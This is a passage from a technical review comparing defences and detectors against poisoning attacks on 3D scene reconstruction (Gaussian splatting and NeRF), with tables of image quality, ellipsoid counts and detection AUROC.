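| Spectral Defense | 7.05 → 1.88 | 24.4 → 11.5 | 27.14 → 29.07 |

(DefenseSplat's "bonsai" score is for the version without the loss against needles.)

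RemedyGS gives the best pictures of the three defences, averaging 27.31 dB over all nine scenes, 0.2 dB below the fit to clean photographs. The groups used different setups, so small gaps between defences mean little. None of the three papers includes the other two defences in its main comparison.

The blur brought the count below that of a clean fit and recovered 1.7 of the 2.8 dB that the attack had removed on average. Li and colleagues reject it mainly because it lowers quality by up to 9 dB for honest users. But that figure comes from synthetic objects, where the results are odd: blurred photographs of a ficus gave 22.93 dB when clean and 31.41 dB when poisoned. A blur should not work better on damaged photographs, so the two tests probably used different settings. On clean photographs of "bonsai", the blur lowered quality by 0.28 dB. DefenseSplat is also a kind of blur, and comparing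 it with an ordinary blur of equal strength would show what the wavelets add.

Capping the number of ellipsoids makes pictures worse than using no defence, because by the time the limit is reached, speckled surfaces have taken ellipsoids that other surfaces need. But the result depends heavily on the limit chosen. Chen and colleagues tested a cap of 0.8 million, although every scene in Mip-NeRF 360 needs at least 1.2 million ellipsoids even without an attack, and "garden" needs 5.7 million. Their result for "garden", 18.99 dB, mostly shows that the cap was too low for that scene.

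### How RemedyGS and Spectral Defense could fail

The detector in RemedyGS correctly classified 97% of images of synthetic objects, 99% on Mip-NeRF 360 and 94% on Tanks & Temples. The last rate would mean 18 errors in a set of 300 photographs. A false alarm removes some detail from a clean photograph. On clean photographs of the ficus, the defence lowered PSNR by 1.1 dB, but it changed almost nothing for three other clean scenes.

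The detector is also the obvious place to attack, because a photograph that it labels as clean skips the purifier. An attacker who knows the detector could raise total variation and keep the detector's output at "clean" in the same optimisation. PGD usually fools small convolutional classifiers like this one. Li and colleagues report that RemedyGS withstands adaptive attacks, but the mutual-information objective that Qiao and colleagues attribute to them includes neither the detector nor the purifier. In the supplement, Li and colleagues also test a victim that runs Scaffold-GS, which changes the victim's software but not what the attacker knows. In that test, RemedyGS improves image quality by more than 1 dB over the simple defences.

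Spectral Defense is more complicated. The Fourier transform of a narrow ellipsoid spreads over high frequencies, so Chen and colleagues calculate a weight from its smallest extent $\sigma_{\min}$:

$$W=\big(1-e^{-2\pi^2t^2\sigma_{\min}^2}\big)^2,\qquad t=8$$

An ellipsoid 0.01 units thick gets a weight of 0.014, and one 0.05 units thick gets 0.92. The defence multiplies this weight by the number of camera rays that hit the ellipsoid, and every 100 steps it deletes the 3% to 5% of ellipsoids with the lowest product. Only the thinnest direction affects the weight, so a broad, flat disc on a real wall gets the same low weight as a speck of the same thickness. The ray count presumably keeps most such discs from being deleted. Because $t$ is fixed, the result also depends on the scale of the scene, which is arbitrary in many reconstructions.

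The second part of the defence concerns the direction of fine detail in the renderings. Chen and colleagues found that clean images spread their high-frequency energy fairly evenly over all directions, while attacked ones concentrate it. They divide the directions into 36 sectors, calculate the share of energy $P_b$ in each, and add a loss

$$L_{\mathrm{ani}}=1+\frac{1}{\log 36}\sum_{b=1}^{36}P_b\log P_b$$

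The loss is zero if all sectors have equal shares and 0.81 if two sectors share all the energy. A brick wall or a window blind also has strongly directional detail, so the loss could penalise real structure. An attacker could probably avoid the penalty with speckles that have no preferred direction.

Spectral Defense is also less selective than its description suggests. On clean photographs from Mip-NeRF 360, it cut the average number of ellipsoids by 70%, from 3.19 million to 0.95 million. Many of the removed ellipsoids may have been redundant, as is common in splatting, but the comparison covers only counts and memory, so it doesn't show how much detail honest customers lose.

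### Detecting a poisoned scene

A service may prefer to reject suspicious uploads. In *Characterizing Detectability in 3DGS Poisoning*, Bui-Huynh, Ngo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Poison-3DGS to find where in the splatting process an attack becomes noticeable. It contains 37 clean scenes and 414 poisoned variants, made with four methods. Two are StealthAttack, which plants an object visible from one camera position, and Poison-splat. The other two, 3D-GSW and GuardSplat, are watermarking methods that hide a message in a finished model. They are included because the benchmark defines poisoning as any unauthorised change to the model.

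Detectors examine the scene at four stages: the photographs, the 3D information computed from them, the course of training, and the finished ellipsoids. None of the detectors learned from poisoned examples. Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned scene as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the best detector at each stage.

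| Stage | StealthAttack | Poison-splat | 3D-GSW | GuardSplat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.768 | 0.496 | – | – |
| 3D information | 0.766 | 0.594 | – | – |
| Training | 0.780 | 0.598 | – | – |
| Finished model | 0.681 | 0.806 | 0.689 | 0.488 |

StealthAttack can be detected at several stages. One detector finds the pasted object by looking for odd image patches, another finds the added points in the sparse point cloud, and a third flags unusually large gradients during training. Bui-Huynh and colleagues conclude that the attack is easiest to detect during training. But with only 37 clean scenes, the standard error of the detection results is at least 0.04, so the differences between the first three stages could easily be chance. The training signal comes from the fading noise that StealthAttack adds to the other photographs, which an attacker can leave out with little effect on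 the planted object.

A network trained to fill in missing ellipsoids can detect Poison-splat in the finished model from the ellipsoids' abnormal sizes and density. The attack can also be detected in the photographs, where the RemedyGS detector recognised poisoned images with at least 94% accuracy. Bui-Huynh and colleagues' description of the attack as barely detectable in photographs is therefore too broad. Their benchmark's image detectors scored low, but this seems to reflect the choice of detectors more than a lack of evidence in the photographs. Those detectors were built to find pasted or retouched regions, while the RemedyGS detector had trained on photographs poisoned by the same attack. The benchmark also includes harder cases, in which the perturbations are weaker or only some of a scene's photographs are poisoned.

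All three detectors did slightly worse than guessing on GuardSplat, which changes only the coefficients for direction-dependent colour and leaves shapes and positions alone. ComplicitSplat hides false textures in the same coefficients. Its changes are much larger, so these detectors might find them, but the benchmark does not include ComplicitSplat or GaussTrap.

Even the best detector would be hard to use. It examines finished models, and to catch 95% of the Poison-splat scenes it also flags 49% of the clean ones. For StealthAttack, the lowest false-positive rate at the same detection rate is 62%, from a detector that examines the photographs. The detectors of finished models compare each scene with an average of clean scenes, but clean scenes differ a lot from one another. Counting ellipsoids has the same problem, since a clean "bicycle" scene needs 5.8 million, almost as many as the 6.1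 million in a poisoned "bonsai".

### Losses that ignore outliers

A set of photographs of a public place usually includes a few with passers-by or moving shadows, which are inconsistent with the rest. Robust losses give little or no weight to pixels that fit badly. RobustNeRF, a 2023 method, leaves out pixels with large errors but also takes their neighbours into account, so that it removes whole regions and keeps isolated fine details.

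Suppose a passer-by makes a surface point 80 levels too dark in five of 25 photographs. A fit by squared error makes the point 16 levels too dark, while a robust loss drops the five photographs and recovers the right colour. A robust loss should also reject an object that an attacker pastes into a few photographs. In principle, StealthAttack avoids this defence because the ellipsoids it adds already show the planted object when fitting begins. The pixels in the altered photograph therefore have small errors, and the loss keeps them.

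A faint perturbation, such as a change of 8 levels, does not stand out from the errors that even a good NeRF makes. Perturbations that agree across views leave no error once the model has learned them. If an attacker adds 32 levels to the same point in 20 of 25 photographs, squared error shifts the colour by 25.6 levels. A robust loss may treat the five unaltered photographs as outliers and shift the colour by the full 32. These figures are calculated, not tested on NeRFail, but they suggest that robust losses help only while most of the photographs are unaltered.

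In tests, Poison-splat works against splatting even though splatting's standard loss is already less sensitive to outliers than squared error. A loss that drops badly fitting pixels might be a better defence, because new ellipsoids form where errors are large. But real texture also fits badly early in training, so such a loss could block real detail along with the speckles.

Warped photographs would be even harder to defend against. Wu and colleagues warped each photograph differently, so no majority of them agree. Changing the fitting loss cannot protect a generalizable NeRF, because it isn't fitted to the new scene.

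### What a guarantee would require

All the results so far come from particular attacks, and a better attack could always do more damage. A certified bound would rule that out. For a rendered colour $C(I)$ computed from photographs $I$, it would state that

$$\|C(I+\delta)-C(I)\|\le\eta\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Adversarial training, DefenseSplat and RemedyGS come with no formal guarantee of robustness. The RemedyGS paper includes a theorem, but it is about how much information the purified image keeps about the clean one, and is used to justify the training loss. Ruan, Dong and colleagues' certificate covers a classifier under changes of viewpoint, not a reconstruction from altered photographs.

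A crude cap on the number of ellipsoids is the only defence with a firm guarantee, though only for the use of computing resources. A program limited to two million ellipsoids will never exceed that number, whatever the photographs contain. Memory is harder to bound, since it also depends on how much of the image each ellipsoid covers.

A guarantee for image quality is much harder to get. Randomised smoothing, a standard method for classifiers, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the outputs. Applied to a generalizable NeRF, it would give a bound on each rendered channel $g$, scaled from 0 to 1:

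$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(g(I+\delta))-\Phi^{-1}(g(I))\big|\le\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Take $s=0.25$, which is 64 levels and would already spoil the source views. To keep a mid-grey pixel within 25 levels of its proper value, $\|\delta\|_2$ must stay below 0.063. That allows the attacker to change a single value in a single photograph by 16 levels. NeRFool's budget of 8 levels, applied to four photographs of 1,008 by 756 pixels, permits a norm of 95, about 1,500 times as much.

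Limiting the number of altered photographs is more promising. If a model gave each surface point the median of its colours in the photographs, an attacker who altered fewer than half of those photographs could not push the point's colour outside the range of the unaltered values, however large the perturbations. But this assumes that the program knows which pixels show the same point, and PoInit-of-View and PatchPoison attack that matching step.

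### The tests side by side

The results for Poison-splat are averages over Mip-NeRF 360 unless the table names a scene, and "M" stands for millions of ellipsoids.

| Defence | Attack tested | Result | Clean cost | Adaptive attack tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pretraining (GNT) | NeRFool, ε = 8 | 15.11 → 22.04 dB | 1.0 dB | Only NeRFool itself |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (IBRNet) | NeRFool, ε = 8 | 12.56 → 25.39 dB | 0.3 dB | Only NeRFool itself |
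| DefenseSplat | Poison-splat | 5.91 → 2.16 M, 25.18 → 27.47 dB | 0.3 to 3 dB | Yes, but not aimed at the filter |
| Blur | Poison-splat | 7.04 → 1.70 M, 24.70 → 26.45 dB | 0.3 dB on "bonsai", far more on synthetic objects | No |
| Cap on ellipsoids | Poison-splat | 7.04 → 3.77 M, 24.70 → 22.57 dB | Depends on the limit | No, but the count cannot exceed the limit |
| RemedyGS | Poison-splat | 7.04 → 2.50 M, 24.70 → 27.31 dB | 0 to 1.1 dB on four scenes | Yes, but apparently not aimed at the detector |
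| Spectral Defense | Poison-splat | 7.05 → 1.88 M, "bonsai" 27.14 → 29.07 dB | 70% fewer ellipsoids | Not in the main results |
| Detectors in Poison-3DGS | StealthAttack, Poison-splat, two watermarks | Best AUROC from 0.488 to 0.806 | At least 49% false alarms when catching 95% | No |
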